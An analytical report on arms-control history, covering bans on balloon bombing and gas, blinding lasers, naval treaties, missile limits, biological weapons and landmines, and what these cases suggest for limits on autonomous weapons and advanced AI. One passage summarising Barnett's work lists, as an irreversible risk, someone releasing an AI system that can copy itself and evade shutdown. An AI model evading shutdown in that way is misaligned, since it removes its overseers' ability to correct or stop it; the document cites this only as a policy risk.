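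The great powers changed positions between the first and second bans on discharging projectiles and explosives from balloons. Germany, France, Italy, Japan and Russia all joined the first ban, but Britain did not, according to the Dutch government's treaty list (Dutch Treaty Database, *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives*). That ban ended on 4 September 1905. In 1907 a second conference adopted a new ban, which was to last until the close of a third conference, according to the British text in the foreign ministry's archive (FCDO, 1910). The third conference never met. Britain and the United States joined the second ban, but the other five powers are not listed even as signatories (Dutch Treaty Database, *Declaration prohibiting the discharge of projectiles and explosives from balloons*).

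The powers switched sides as their prospects changed. Around 1899 Lord Wolseley, one of Britain's most senior soldiers, argued for experiments with bombing from balloons because superior weapons could make up for small numbers. By 1907 Britain feared that aircraft would threaten its naval supremacy, while France, Germany and Italy had made progress in aviation and expected to benefit from it. These events fit the theory that a limit becomes harder to agree on once states can see who will gain. They also show the risk of an expiry date, which let the leading states lawfully abandon the limit just as the weapon was becoming useful.

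The 1907 conference renewed the ban, but only for wars between its parties. Germany had not joined, so the ban did not cover its war with Britain, although CNAS says that Germany launched airship raids in 1914 despite it. A separate rule from 1907 did forbid attacks on undefended towns "by whatever means". All sides were soon bombing each other's cities, and German raids killed about 1,400 people in Britain.

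Governments kept trying to limit aerial bombing between the wars. Lawyers drafted rules in 1923 that prohibited bombing intended to terrorise civilians, but states never adopted them. At the disarmament conference of 1932–34, the United States proposed abolishing bombers. Some governments objected that civilian aircraft would make such a ban worthless.

When war began in 1939, Britain, France and Germany all promised President Roosevelt that they would not bomb civilians. Germany then bombed Warsaw, arguing that the city was a lawful target because it had defences. Poland could do little to retaliate, but Britain could, and for almost a year Germany avoided deliberate attacks on British cities. On 24 August 1940 several German bombers lost their way at night and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and both countries went on to attack cities deliberately. CNAS attributes the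 collapse of this restraint to accident, miscalculation and anger, and finds no sign that either side had suddenly decided escalation was in its interest.

### Poison gas, 1899 to 1945

The 1899 conference also banned shells whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. Since no army had such shells, nobody could say what the first army to adopt them would gain.

The ban failed in the first year of the First World War. French troops threw tear gas grenades in August 1914, and Germany fired shells filled with irritants that October and in January 1915, with little or no effect. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German soldiers opened 5,730 canisters by hand and released 170 tons of chlorine, which injured or killed about 6,000 French troops. Germany answered protests by saying that the ban covered only projectiles. Britain released chlorine in the same way a few months later, and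 before long both sides were firing gas shells, which the ban plainly did cover.

Race pressure played some part in Germany's decision to use gas. CNAS reports that Germany feared France would use gas first. American newspapers had described a nonexistent French gas shell, and CNAS suggests that the story may have pushed Germany to hurry. But by the spring of 1915 every army was also desperate to break the stalemate in the trenches, so Germany would have had a reason to use gas even if it had thought France had none.

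Gas was less effective in the First World War than the armies that used it had hoped. By the end of the war they had fired 66 million gas shells and developed 21 toxic agents, but troops with protective equipment seldom died from gas. It killed about 90,000 people, less than 1% of the war's dead.

In 1925 states agreed to the Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons. Many governments declared that they would no longer be bound if an enemy used gas first. In the Second World War, Britain, the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union each held tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas. Germany murdered people with gas in the Holocaust, but none of the four made significant use of it in battle. Japan used some against China, which had no chemical weapons of its own.

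Each side probably held back mainly because it expected retaliation and knew that gas would not decide the war. Britain, for example, considered using gas against a German invasion but expected ordinary bombs to work better on the beaches. The limit was also simple. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that "no gas" avoids the questions that "some gas" raises about how much, where and against whom. Limits on bombing were not as simple, and a navigation error at night was enough to break them.

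The early ban on gas collapsed, and the one that mostly held came after armies had used the weapon on an enormous scale. By then they knew how little it achieved, and the public knew what it did to people. This knowledge came in time to be useful, largely because gas had proved not worth the effort, whereas Collingridge's dilemma suggests that such knowledge comes too late. The ban's later failures, including Egypt's use of gas in Yemen in the 1960s and the Syrian government's use of it against its own people, mostly involved victims who could not retaliate with gas.

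### Blinding lasers, 1995

By the 1980s armies were using lasers to measure distances and guide weapons, and lasers could clearly also blind soldiers. Sweden and Switzerland proposed a ban on blinding laser weapons in 1986, and the Red Cross organised meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991. Many governments dismissed such weapons as science fiction until early 1995, when manufacturers advertised two laser weapons that could be used against people.

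The ICRC post argues that this helped the campaign by ending the indifference of governments that had thought the danger distant. It concludes that the best time to regulate is the "viability window", when a usable weapon is about to arrive but nobody has yet used it in battle.

The United States had the most to lose from a ban on blinding lasers, but did not block it. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, a 2015 memorandum in favour of banning autonomous weapons, reports that the United States and China were both developing lasers to injure eyesight. The American government dropped its programme shortly before the treaty conference, but insisted on remaining free to use lasers for targeting, range-finding and disabling optical equipment. Protocol IV, which states adopted in October 1995, allows these uses and bans only lasers designed to blind people permanently.

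Human Rights Watch believes that the prospect of a short lead helped persuade armed forces to accept a ban on blinding lasers. The weapon would have cost about as much as a rifle, and experts at one of the Red Cross meetings predicted that rich countries would have it to themselves for 20 or 30 years at most. On this account, armies decided they would rather nobody had the weapon than everybody. The explanation is plausible, but the memorandum gives no direct evidence of how any defence ministry reasoned, and 20 years would be a long lead for most weapons. The simpler explanation is that armies gave up very little, because they could still use lasers that dazzle an enemy temporarily.

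The ban appears to have worked. Human Rights Watch found in 2015 that nobody, including states outside the protocol, had produced the weapons or used them in war. But no army has faced a defeat that permanently blinding the enemy might have prevented, so the rule has never been under the kind of pressure that led armies to break the early ban on gas.

Human Rights Watch acknowledges that autonomous weapons are a much broader class than blinding lasers and, unlike them, could transform war. It argues that these differences make a ban more urgent. The differences also make a ban harder to get, since the comparisons across many weapons found that states resist limits most when a weapon is valuable.

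### Timing and military value

The four histories contain five rules, because gas had both an early ban and a late one.

| Rule | Earlier use in battle | Military value when the rule came under pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive bullets, 1868 | Hardly any | Low against people, high against equipment | Held against people only |
| Bombing from balloons, 1899 | Hardly any | Rising fast by 1907 | Expired, and the leaders in aviation did not renew it |
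| Gas shells, 1899 | None | High hopes in 1915 | Collapsed |
| All poison gas, 1925 | Very heavy | Low against an enemy that could retaliate | Mostly held in the Second World War |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | None | Low | Held, without a hard test |

Military value predicts the results better than timing does. Two of the four early rules held, at least for the uses their drafters cared about most, and both covered weapons that armies could do without. The other two failed after armies came to see the weapons they covered as useful or even decisive. The late rule on gas did better than the early one, once armies had stopped expecting much from it.

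Some rules were easier to sign early. Germany, France and Italy accepted a limit on bombing in 1899 that they would not accept in 1907. But signing early did not protect a rule from pressure once states learned what the weapon could do.

States do not always adopt early proposals. In 1899 Russia also proposed a ban on submarines, which many delegates thought would be useful only for defending coasts, and the conference rejected it. The five rules that states adopted cannot show how often early attempts succeed, because they exclude rejected proposals and any weapons that nobody thought to discuss in time.

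Race pressure also played a mixed role in these cases. Fear that a rival would go first probably contributed to the use of gas in 1915. In 1907 the countries likely to lead in aviation refused a limit that a worried naval power wanted, apparently more from ambition than distrust. But in 1868 the country that had invented the weapon proposed the ban, and in 1995 the United States gave up its own programme. Countries that are ahead do sometimes accept equal limits, at least when their lead is worth little.

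### Whether failed rules help later ones

One argument for early rules is that they can be useful even if they fail at first. Lawyers and diplomats build new rules out of old ones, so a failed rule can still supply wording, precedents and a sense of what is shameful. On this view, the value of an early rule depends on both what it prevents and what later negotiators make of it.

In the 1890s Britain made an expanding bullet at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, that opened up inside the body. Because it did not explode, the government could say that it complied with the 1868 ban on exploding bullets, but critics in Parliament answered that it broke the spirit of the agreement. The 1899 Hague conference banned expanding bullets in a declaration that refers to the 1868 one. Britain accepted the new ban in 1907, partly because it was worried about its reputation. Rivalry also helped, since other governments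 supported the ban because they believed it would mainly hurt Britain.

The rules on bombing took much longer to lead to binding law. The League of Nations invoked the 1923 rules, which states had never adopted, when it condemned air raids on Spanish and Chinese cities in the 1930s, and a Tokyo court cited them in 1963 when it considered the atomic bombings. States agreed on binding rules for air attacks on targets on land in 1977. Similarly, the 1899 ban on gas shells had marked gas as illegitimate before the First World War, which may have made gas easier to outlaw in 1925.

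It is harder to show that the early rules caused the later ones. Armies had gassed hundreds of thousands of soldiers before 1925 and destroyed dozens of cities before 1977, and governments might have acted on that experience even without an earlier treaty. The argument also draws on weapons for which a later rule appeared, whereas no successful rule on crossbows followed the medieval Church's failed bans.

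A badly drafted early rule can also give a government a lawful-sounding reason for doing what the rule was meant to prevent. Germany defended its chlorine attack by pointing out that the ban mentioned projectiles and not canisters, and it defended the bombing of Warsaw by pointing to the word "undefended" in the 1907 rule.

Negotiators do reuse earlier texts, and a failed rule can keep a subject on the agenda. But it remains unproven that an early failure makes later success more likely. Even if it does, the rules of 1977 came 78 years after the first limit on bombing, too late to protect people from the air raids in between. The possibility that failed rules help later negotiations is a reason to keep the Geneva drafts on autonomous weapons, but a weak reason to accept loose wording just to get something signed.

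### Whether military AI is still at an early stage

In March 2023 the American government said it was too soon to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. A State Department spokesman told the American defence news site Breaking Defense (*'Not the right time'*) that states still had "basic disagreements" about which weapons they were discussing and what the problem was, so talks would probably fail. The United States wanted states first to clarify how existing law applied, using a proposal it had made with Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea. It also feared that a treaty would hold back useful technology in the countries that obeyed it, while missing other dangers, such as software that mistakes a hospital for a military base and misleads the person who gives the order to fire.

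Three years later the chair of the expert group, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, warned that waiting could make it too late. "We will be overtaken by technological developments," he told Reuters (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*). If Washington and the chair were both right, negotiations would have been timely for at most three years. Both also had a stake in the answer, since Washington opposed a treaty and the chair was trying to get 128 governments to agree on a text within six months.

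Whether limits can still be agreed early depends on the weapon. The American Aegis and Patriot air defence systems have automatic modes in which a computer identifies incoming threats, chooses among them and fires. One of these systems killed friendly aircrew in 2003. Israel's Harpy drone circles over an area and attacks radars when it detects their signals. The time for early regulation of weapons like these passed long ago, and armies depend on them.

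Weapons that choose human targets where civilians are present are at an earlier stage. Le Poidevin reports concern about AI-assisted, semi-autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza. A person normally still helps decide whether to attack with a semi-autonomous weapon, so this is evidence that armies rely on AI in battle, but not that they have widely handed over the choice of targets. Ukraine has also fielded simple drones that may have attacked without a person approving each target. Such weapons have probably reached the viability window or just passed it.

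Seeking limits before a weapon is widely used may not help as much with autonomous drones as it did with blinding lasers. The idea of a viability window, when a weapon is nearly ready and governments will agree to limit it, rests largely on that single success, and armies did not much want the lasers. Germany's belief that a rival would soon have poison gas seems to have encouraged it to use its own in 1915. News that a weapon is nearly ready can frighten governments into a treaty or an arms race, probably depending on how useful they expect the weapon to be. Governments are now learning from a war in progress how useful autonomous drones are.

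### Which losses of control can be reversed

Agreeing on limits late matters less if governments can undo what has happened in the meantime. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examines this question for advanced AI in general, not for weapons. He considers a possible international agreement that would cap the computing power used to train AI systems and move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres. He lists fifteen developments that could make such an agreement unworkable and rates how easily governments could reverse each one.

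| Rating | Developments |
|---|---|
| Reversible | Developers learn to evade chip monitoring; AI companies gain political influence; states refuse inspections; states lack the will to punish violations |
| Difficult to reverse | Chips spread beyond what governments can track; chip production spreads; developers learn to train one system across many small sites; limits on research fail; society comes to depend on AI; power spreads among more states, or the great powers go to war |
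| Almost impossible to reverse | Training becomes more efficient; new methods need far less computing power or get more from systems after training; someone creates a catastrophically dangerous system; someone releases it; someone releases a system that can copy itself and evade shutdown |

Most of the last group consists of knowledge and software, which people cannot easily unlearn or recall. Barnett cites estimates suggesting that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. In two years, a system that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 1,100 at the slow rate and about three at the fast rate, for the same training time. A cap on computing power would then restrict very little. Deleting a dangerous system would not solve the problem either, because training leaves copies on many machines and no government could prove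 to its rivals that it had destroyed them all.

Barnett argues that nobody can recognise the point of no return in advance, so governments should act before they are sure they need to. He recommends steps that fall well short of a halt, such as tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated, developing ways to monitor what chips are doing and exchanging information with rival governments. This partly answers Collingridge, because a government can keep open the option of controlling a technology without knowing how harmful it will be, as long as doing so places little burden on it. But the ratings are Barnett's own judgements, and he does not test them against earlier technologies.

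Only some of this carries over to autonomous weapons. Software that guides a small drone to its target probably needs far less computing power than the systems Barnett has in mind, so monitoring large data centres would not reveal who was developing it. Refusal to accept inspections is one of the main obstacles to verified limits on weapons, but Barnett considers it reversible because a government can change its mind. He points out that Washington and Moscow accepted intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

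The problem of proving deletion still applies in full. Some states had produced chemical weapons for decades, yet by 2022 international inspectors had verified the destruction of 99% of declared stocks. Inspectors can count shells and watch workers destroy them. But a state that agreed to remove a banned targeting program from its drones could keep a copy on a pocket-sized device and reinstall it on the whole fleet in the first hours of a war.

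## Limits on weapons states already had or were deploying

Armies already use some autonomous weapons, so a binding rule would make armies give up something they already have. States have accepted such rules before, even during arms races. The great naval powers signed limits in 1922, and the United States and the Soviet Union did the same in 1972. Both times, the states kept competing in weapons that the agreements left out.

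### The Washington Naval Treaty, 1922

Three of the countries that won the First World War ended it with large plans for new warships. Japan's parliament had voted for a fleet of eight battleships and eight battlecruisers, and the U.S. Congress had approved the biggest naval expansion in the country's history, according to a U.S. Naval Institute account of the naval treaties. Somogyi and Blanton note in *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2022) that President Wilson proposed more than 50 further major ships in 1919, which would have made the American fleet larger than Britain's.

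Britain had more ships, but the United States had the money to overtake it. A country that pulled ahead could threaten its rivals' trade and colonies. But battleships took years to build and rivals could see them under construction, so a rival with enough money had time to build its own.

Wilson's successor, Warren Harding, invited the other naval powers to Washington in November 1921. He planned to talk to them patiently and, if they refused to limit their navies, to say "God damn you, it's a race!" The threat was believable because the United States could best afford a race and was the most likely to win it. But Harding proposed to stop the race largely for domestic reasons. The country was in a recession, Congress had called for a conference on arms limits, and he wanted to take back the initiative from the Senate.

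Britain accepted naval equality with the United States because it expected to lose its lead anyway. Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*, argues that continuing to compete in shipbuilding would have ended in American superiority and made an enemy of Britain's largest trading partner and creditor.

The treaty limited the total tonnage of each navy's capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and of its aircraft carriers. The figures below come from the treaty text in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), in Foreign Relations of the United States.

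| | Capital ships it could keep at first | Long-term limit on capital ships (tons) | Limit on aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 22 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 10 | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 10 | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 10 | 175,000 | 60,000 |

With a few exceptions, the five countries also agreed to start no new capital ships for ten years. They had to make surplus ships unfit for battle within six months and finish scrapping them within eighteen. According to Hall, the conference disposed of seventy battleships. There were no inspectors, but each government had to report the size and dates of every replacement ship.

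Japan was the hardest to satisfy. Its naval planners estimated that an attacking fleet needed to be about 50% stronger than the defender. If Japan had 70% of America's tonnage, the American fleet would be 43% stronger, slightly less than an attacker needed by this estimate. If Japan had 60%, the American fleet would be 67% stronger. The American navy wanted to hold Japan to 50%.

Japan accepted 60% in return for an American and British promise not to build new bases or fortify existing ones on most of their western Pacific islands. An American fleet would then have to fight far from its repair yards, which partly made up for Japan's smaller fleet. The bargain worked because the two sides could trade one kind of military advantage for another. American codebreakers had also read Japan's diplomatic cables, which confirmed press reports of what Tokyo would accept.

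### Competition moves to cruisers and aircraft carriers

The treaty limited smaller warships to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit their number. Navies therefore began building cruisers up to both limits. According to Hall, designers aimed for the most powerful ship that would escape the rules on capital ships, and people often called the result a "Washington" cruiser.

Britain, Japan and the United States met in Geneva in 1927 to extend naval limits to smaller warships, but failed to agree. Britain wanted 70 cruisers to protect its scattered trade routes, the United States wanted to apply the battleship ratios to smaller ships, and Japan wanted a better ratio than it had accepted in 1922. An American admiral threatened Japan with an arms race backed by his country's "unlimited wealth". A similar threat had accompanied the successful talks in 1921, but this one only caused resentment.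 Neither President Coolidge nor Prime Minister Baldwin had staked much on the talks in Geneva.

Three years later the same countries agreed to limit cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Their navies were still rivals, but the stock market had crashed in 1929 and governments were desperate to cut spending. All three countries also had new leaders who wanted an achievement for peace. Money and domestic politics explain the change between 1927 and 1930 better than any change in the pressure to compete.

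The battleship limits clearly held navies back, because they were below what the largest navies already had. The effect of the 1930 limits on smaller ships is harder to judge, because Britain and the United States stayed well under them until about 1934. Hall believes that the treaty headed off an imminent cruiser race. But Winston Churchill, then Britain's finance minister, had argued in 1927 that economic circumstances restrained navies more than treaties did, and the small building programmes of the early 1930s fit his view as well as they fit Hall's.

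The treaty limited battleships, then the most powerful warships, but it also encouraged the development of the aircraft carriers that later replaced them. Navies had used most of their battleship allowance but very little of their carrier allowance, and the treaty let each country convert two unwanted capital ships into carriers. The United States converted the *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, and Japan converted the *Akagi* and *Kaga*. Somogyi and Blanton think these provisions contributed significantly to the later dominance of carriers in naval warfare.

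### Why the naval limits ended

Many Japanese officers never accepted the 60% ratio. When Japan agreed to it, Vice Admiral Kanji Kato declared that "war with America starts today!" and spent the next decade building a faction against the treaty. The 1930 agreement gave Japan almost 70% of American tonnage in smaller ships overall but little more than 60% in heavy cruisers. Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi argued that refusing the agreement would set off a race Japan could not win. He got it approved with the emperor's help, but an attacker shot him six weeks later, and he eventually died of his wounds. Kato's faction then drove the treaty's supporters out of influential navy posts.

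Japan also cheated. According to Hall, it declared two classes of cruiser at the permitted 10,000 tons when they reportedly displaced about 3,000 tons more. Rivals could easily count ships, but it was harder to tell that a ship was 30% over the limit.

The treaty let any member end the limits for everyone from the end of 1936 by giving two years' notice. Japan gave notice in 1934, after invading Manchuria and leaving the League of Nations. At a last conference it demanded equality with Britain and the United States, and in January 1936 it walked out. The Los Angeles Times responded, "So now for a naval race!" American and British leaders thought they would win a race, and governments had begun to see warship orders as a way out of the Depression.

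Japan seems to have left the naval treaties more out of ambition than distrust. Its admirals complained about the ratio, which they saw as an insult, and there is little sign that they feared American cheating. But they also had security worries, including China and the Soviet Union, that the treaties could not settle.

The limits lasted about fourteen years and saved all five countries money, but Hall argues that they also had a serious drawback. After 1931 they restrained Britain and the United States more than Japan, and the ban on new bases made Japan hard to challenge near its own coast while it expanded in China. Limits that stop an arms race can therefore also protect the state most ready to use the forces it already has.

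Hall sees an unexpected benefit in the 1935 naval agreement between Britain and Germany. It gave Britain an unalarming figure for the size of the German fleet, though it did nothing to slow German shipbuilding. Without that figure, Britain might have built more battleships against an imagined threat and had less money for the aircraft it needed in 1940.

### Submarines and merchant ships

The naval treaties also regulated how submarines fought. Under the existing law of the sea, a warship could attack an enemy warship without warning, but it had to give a merchant ship a chance to surrender and could sink it only after making sure the crew was safe. Submarines could hardly follow the rules for merchant ships because they relied on surprise, were very vulnerable on the surface and had no room for another ship's crew.

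In the First World War, German submarines at first followed the rules. Britain armed its merchant ships and assured the United States that they would never fire first. According to CNAS, Britain secretly told their captains to fire on any submarine that was plainly chasing them, and it also instructed ships to ram submarines on the surface. A German captain who surfaced to give a warning therefore risked his boat. In 1915 the United States proposed that submarines attack merchant ships only to enforce the right to stop and search them. Germany agreed, but Britain refused.

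For two years, Germany alternated between restraining its submarines and letting them attack. One sank the liner *Lusitania* in May 1915, killing more than 1,000 people, and Germany ordered more caution that August after American protests. In January 1917 it abandoned the rules, hoping to break the stalemate, and the United States entered the war against it three months later.

Britain proposed a ban on submarines at the Washington conference, but France and others objected that the problem was how navies used them. The 1930 naval treaty applied the existing rules for surface warships to submarines. A submarine had to put passengers and crew in "a place of safety" before sinking their ship, and lifeboats counted as safe only if the weather was good enough and land or another ship was near.

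In June 1935 the minister in charge of the British navy told Parliament that Germany would accept these rules whether or not other countries did. The Labour politician Aneurin Bevan asked whether a nation close to defeat would keep to them if breaking them could bring victory. The minister replied that to think otherwise was "a policy of despair" (Hansard, 1935). Germany formally joined on 23 November 1936 (UK government, *Procès-Verbal relating to the Rules of Submarine Warfare*). The rules had no expiry date and eventually had 53 parties (lagen.nu, *Procès-verbal on Submarine Warfare of the Treaty of London, 1936*, 1936).

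Bevan's question was too optimistic, because countries dropped the rules long before they were close to defeat. On 3 September 1939 Hitler ordered German submarines to obey them. Britain again armed its merchant ships, whose crews could now call in British warships by radio. Within weeks Germany allowed attacks without warning on several kinds of merchant ship. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan a few hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

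The Nuremberg tribunal found that Karl Dönitz, who had commanded Germany's submarines, had broken the rules of submarine warfare. It did not base his sentence on those breaches, partly because the British and American navies had done similar things.

The submarine rules failed mainly because they required captains to expose themselves to an enemy who had every reason to shoot first. A race to build submarines had little to do with it. Nearly all states had agreed to the rules in peacetime, but their agreement did not reduce the danger to captains in war.

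### Missile defences and multiple warheads, 1972

In the late 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union were competing in two new technologies. Anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs) were meant to shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. Multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) let one missile carry several warheads and send each to a different target. In May 1972 the two governments limited ABMs but not MIRVs.

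Neither the Soviet Union nor the United States had a clear lead in missile defence. The Soviets had started to build a system around Moscow. The United States was planning a more advanced one, which survived in the Senate by one vote in 1969. In theory, a country with a working defence could attack first and then stop its enemy's remaining missiles. But the enemy could add warheads more cheaply than the defender could add interceptors, so a race would have cost both countries a great deal and probably protected neither.

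The 1972 ABM Treaty allowed each country two defensive sites with 100 interceptors each, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one site. The systems needed enormous radars, which satellites could photograph. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found that the two sides checked some of their agreements, including the 1972 agreements, using only satellites and, presumably, spies.

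The United States was about five years ahead in MIRVs. It first tested them in flight in August 1968, and the Soviet Union did so in 1973. Multiple-warhead missiles were a cheap way to hit extra targets, but they also made striking first more attractive for both sides in a crisis. An attacker that aims two warheads at each enemy missile silo uses up two missiles per silo if each missile carries one warhead, but only two-thirds of a missile if each carries three.

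The timing of the tests shaped what the two governments could agree on. Radar could show a missile releasing several warheads during a flight test, but satellite images could not show how many warheads a missile in its silo carried. A test ban would therefore have been fairly easy to check, as long as it began before either side had a reliable weapon.

Talks were about to begin in August 1968, but the United States called them off when Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia. They started in November 1969, after more than a year of American tests. In April 1970 each side proposed a ban that suited its own position:

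- **The United States** would have banned testing and deployment, with inspections on the ground. The Soviet Union would have been left with an untested weapon, while the United States already had plenty of test results.
- **The Soviet Union** would have banned production and deployment but allowed testing. It could then have caught up, and the United States would have had no reliable way to check whether Soviet factories were making the weapon.

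Neither side accepted the other's proposal, and the United States began deploying its first MIRVs two months later. The Senate had just voted 72 to 6 for a mutual halt to new strategic weapons, so public politics at home was not the obstacle. The American armed forces wanted MIRVs partly to overwhelm Soviet missile defences. The ABM Treaty largely removed that reason, but the programme continued, which suggests the United States valued its lead and the extra targets it could hit.

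A second agreement in 1972 froze the number of missile launchers for five years. It allowed the Soviet Union more launchers than the United States, which accepted this partly because it led in warheads and bombers. The freeze did little to limit destructive power. The United States used MIRVs to put three warheads on each of 550 land-based missiles and about ten on each of 496 submarine missiles. It could therefore aim roughly 6,600 warheads separately from 1,046 launchers without breaking the agreement.

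The American lead did not last. The Soviet Union had larger missiles, which could carry more warheads, and by the late 1970s many American officials feared that a Soviet strike could destroy their missile silos. Henry Kissinger, who had run the negotiations for the White House, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought more carefully in 1969 and 1970 about "a MIRVed world".

The ABM Treaty lasted thirty years, partly because the defenses it limited had little military value. The United States closed its only permitted site in 1976, after a few months of operation. The Soviet Union broke the treaty by building a large radar in Siberia, but admitted the violation in 1989 and later dismantled the radar. The United States announced its withdrawal in 2001 because of missiles that North Korea and Iran might develop, a danger that no Russian promise could remove. When the withdrawal took effect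 in 2002, Russia abandoned a 1993 treaty that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles.

### The Biological Weapons Convention, 1972

The United States stopped its biological weapons programme in 1969, before there was a treaty. President Nixon's advisers thought these weapons were unpredictable and added little to a nuclear arsenal. They also worried that American research would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The United States therefore had good reasons to give up one of the most advanced programmes whatever the Soviet Union did, and to want other countries to follow.

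The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. It was the first multilateral treaty to ban a whole category of weapons of mass destruction (Project Ploughshares, *Regulating new tools of warfare*). The treaty has no inspectors, but a member that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

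The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. It set up a nominally civilian organisation, Biopreparat, as cover. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had been responsible.

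Race pressure may have contributed to the Soviet Union's conduct. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who moved to the United States in 1992, recalled believing that the Americans had kept a secret programme too. Without inspections, Washington could not prove that it had stopped. But the lack of inspections would also have suited a government that wanted to be the only one with the weapon. Soviet conduct fits distrust and ambition equally well, and some officials may have been driven by one and some by the other.

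The violation did not lead to a stronger treaty. Negotiators worked on an inspection system from 1995 until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, saying that it would expose government and commercial secrets without catching cheats. Baker notes that governments did greatly strengthen nuclear inspections after Iraq secretly came close to building a bomb at undeclared sites while international inspectors checked the declared ones. All of the strongest nuclear systems he studied grew out of weaker ones, but the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspection system to build on.

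The convention had some value. Most countries have no known programme, and governments that cheat hide it, which limits how openly they can train troops to use the weapons. But one of the two rivals it was supposed to restrain violated it, and the other could not prove this for twenty years.

### Landmines and cluster munitions

The landmine treaty was a response to the harm done by a weapon armies had used for decades, not to an arms race. By the mid-1990s there were more than 110 million mines in 68 countries, and they killed and injured civilians long after the fighting ended. The CCW's 1980 rules were meant to keep mines away from civilians, for example by requiring armies to mark some minefields, but many armies ignored the rules.

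In 1995 only 14 countries at the CCW supported a ban on anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person comes near or touches them. The consensus rule let the others block it, so Canada invited the supporters to negotiate separately, and 122 countries signed the Mine Ban Treaty in 1997. Ninety-four countries signed a similar treaty in 2008 on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, many of which fail to explode and remain dangerous. In the 1999 war over Kosovo, the United States and Britain dropped about 380,000 of these small bombs. At the official failure rate of 5%, that would have left about 19,000 unexploded on the ground.

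The United States, Russia and China joined neither the landmine treaty nor the cluster munitions treaty. Joining would have meant giving up weapons they might use, while many members gave up mines they no longer expected to need. The treaties still changed a good deal. CNAS reports that members of the landmine treaty have removed or destroyed more than 53 million mines, and that no member of the cluster munitions treaty had used the weapons by 2022. The United States also restricted its use of mines in 2014, although it had not signed. But the treaties had not yet been tested by a member that expected an invasion.

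Negotiators also wrote exceptions to keep some states in the treaty. The cluster munitions treaty does not cover a weapon with fewer than ten heavy submunitions if each one can "detect and engage a single target object" and can disable itself. Australia insisted on keeping an artillery shell of this type. The treaty bans weapons that scatter bombs blindly but allows some whose submunitions find their own targets, a capability close to what campaigners against autonomous weapons want to restrict.

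Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was a harder test of these limits. Russian troops used many mines, and minefields were very effective at slowing attacks by both armies. In March 2025 Lithuania became the first country to leave the cluster munitions treaty. Later that year Lithuania, Latvia, Estonia, Finland and Poland gave notice of withdrawal from the Mine Ban Treaty, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. Ukraine said it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty has no provision for suspension and does not let a country leave during a war.

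These countries were responding to a military threat, but race pressure in the strict sense is only part of the explanation. Finland wants mines to slow down a larger army, not to get them before Russia does, and it would probably still want them if Russia destroyed its own. Leaders in the region also argued that it was unfair and dangerous to accept a limit that Russia ignored. A treaty that included Russia would have answered that argument.

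Norway also borders Russia and decided to stay in the Mine Ban Treaty. Although its border with Russia is much shorter than Finland's, its decision shows that the threat alone did not determine whether a state withdrew. Project Ploughshares had argued that negotiations on humanitarian grounds can make a weapon seem less valuable to armies. The withdrawals suggest that a war nearby can quickly reverse this effect.

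A rule that requires states to destroy weapons still constrains them after they leave the treaty. Finland had destroyed about a million mines, so it could not simply take them out of storage when it left. A state can leave with six months' notice, but rebuilding a stockpile takes longer.

### US–Russian nuclear limits after New START

New START, which came into force in 2011, limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Its verification system combined satellite monitoring with inspections and regular data exchanges. Baker found no known major failure in the verification systems of this treaty and its two strongest predecessors.

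New START lapsed despite having good verification. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, citing American support for Ukraine, though it said it would keep to the limits. In September 2025 Russia offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a formal extension or a successor, and President Trump called for a new and better agreement instead.

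China's growing arsenal makes New START harder to replace. The treaty did not bind China, and American officials doubt that limits designed for two countries will be adequate for three. A similar problem had already weakened the 1987 ban on medium-range land-based missiles. Russia complained from 2007 that the ban did not cover China, and then tested a missile that violated it. The United States withdrew in 2019.

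Without data exchanges and inspections, the two governments depend mainly on satellites and spies, as they did in 1972. They can count launchers this way but not the warheads inside them, and both countries can add warheads to missiles they already have. The verification gap that MIRVs created more than fifty years ago therefore matters again.

### When a race leads to a limit and when it does not

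The cases differ mainly in what governments expected to gain by going first.

| Limit | Who was ahead | Expected gain from going first | What happened under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships, 1922 | Britain in ships, the United States in money | A lead that would be costly to keep | Competition moved to cruisers and carriers; Japan left after 14 years |
| Submarine rules, 1930 and 1936 | No clear leader | In battle, often survival | Collapsed soon after war began |
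| Missile defences, 1972 | No clear leader | Doubtful | Held for 30 years, until new threats appeared |
| Multiple warheads | The United States, by about five years | More targets within reach and an advantage in striking first | No limit in 1972 |
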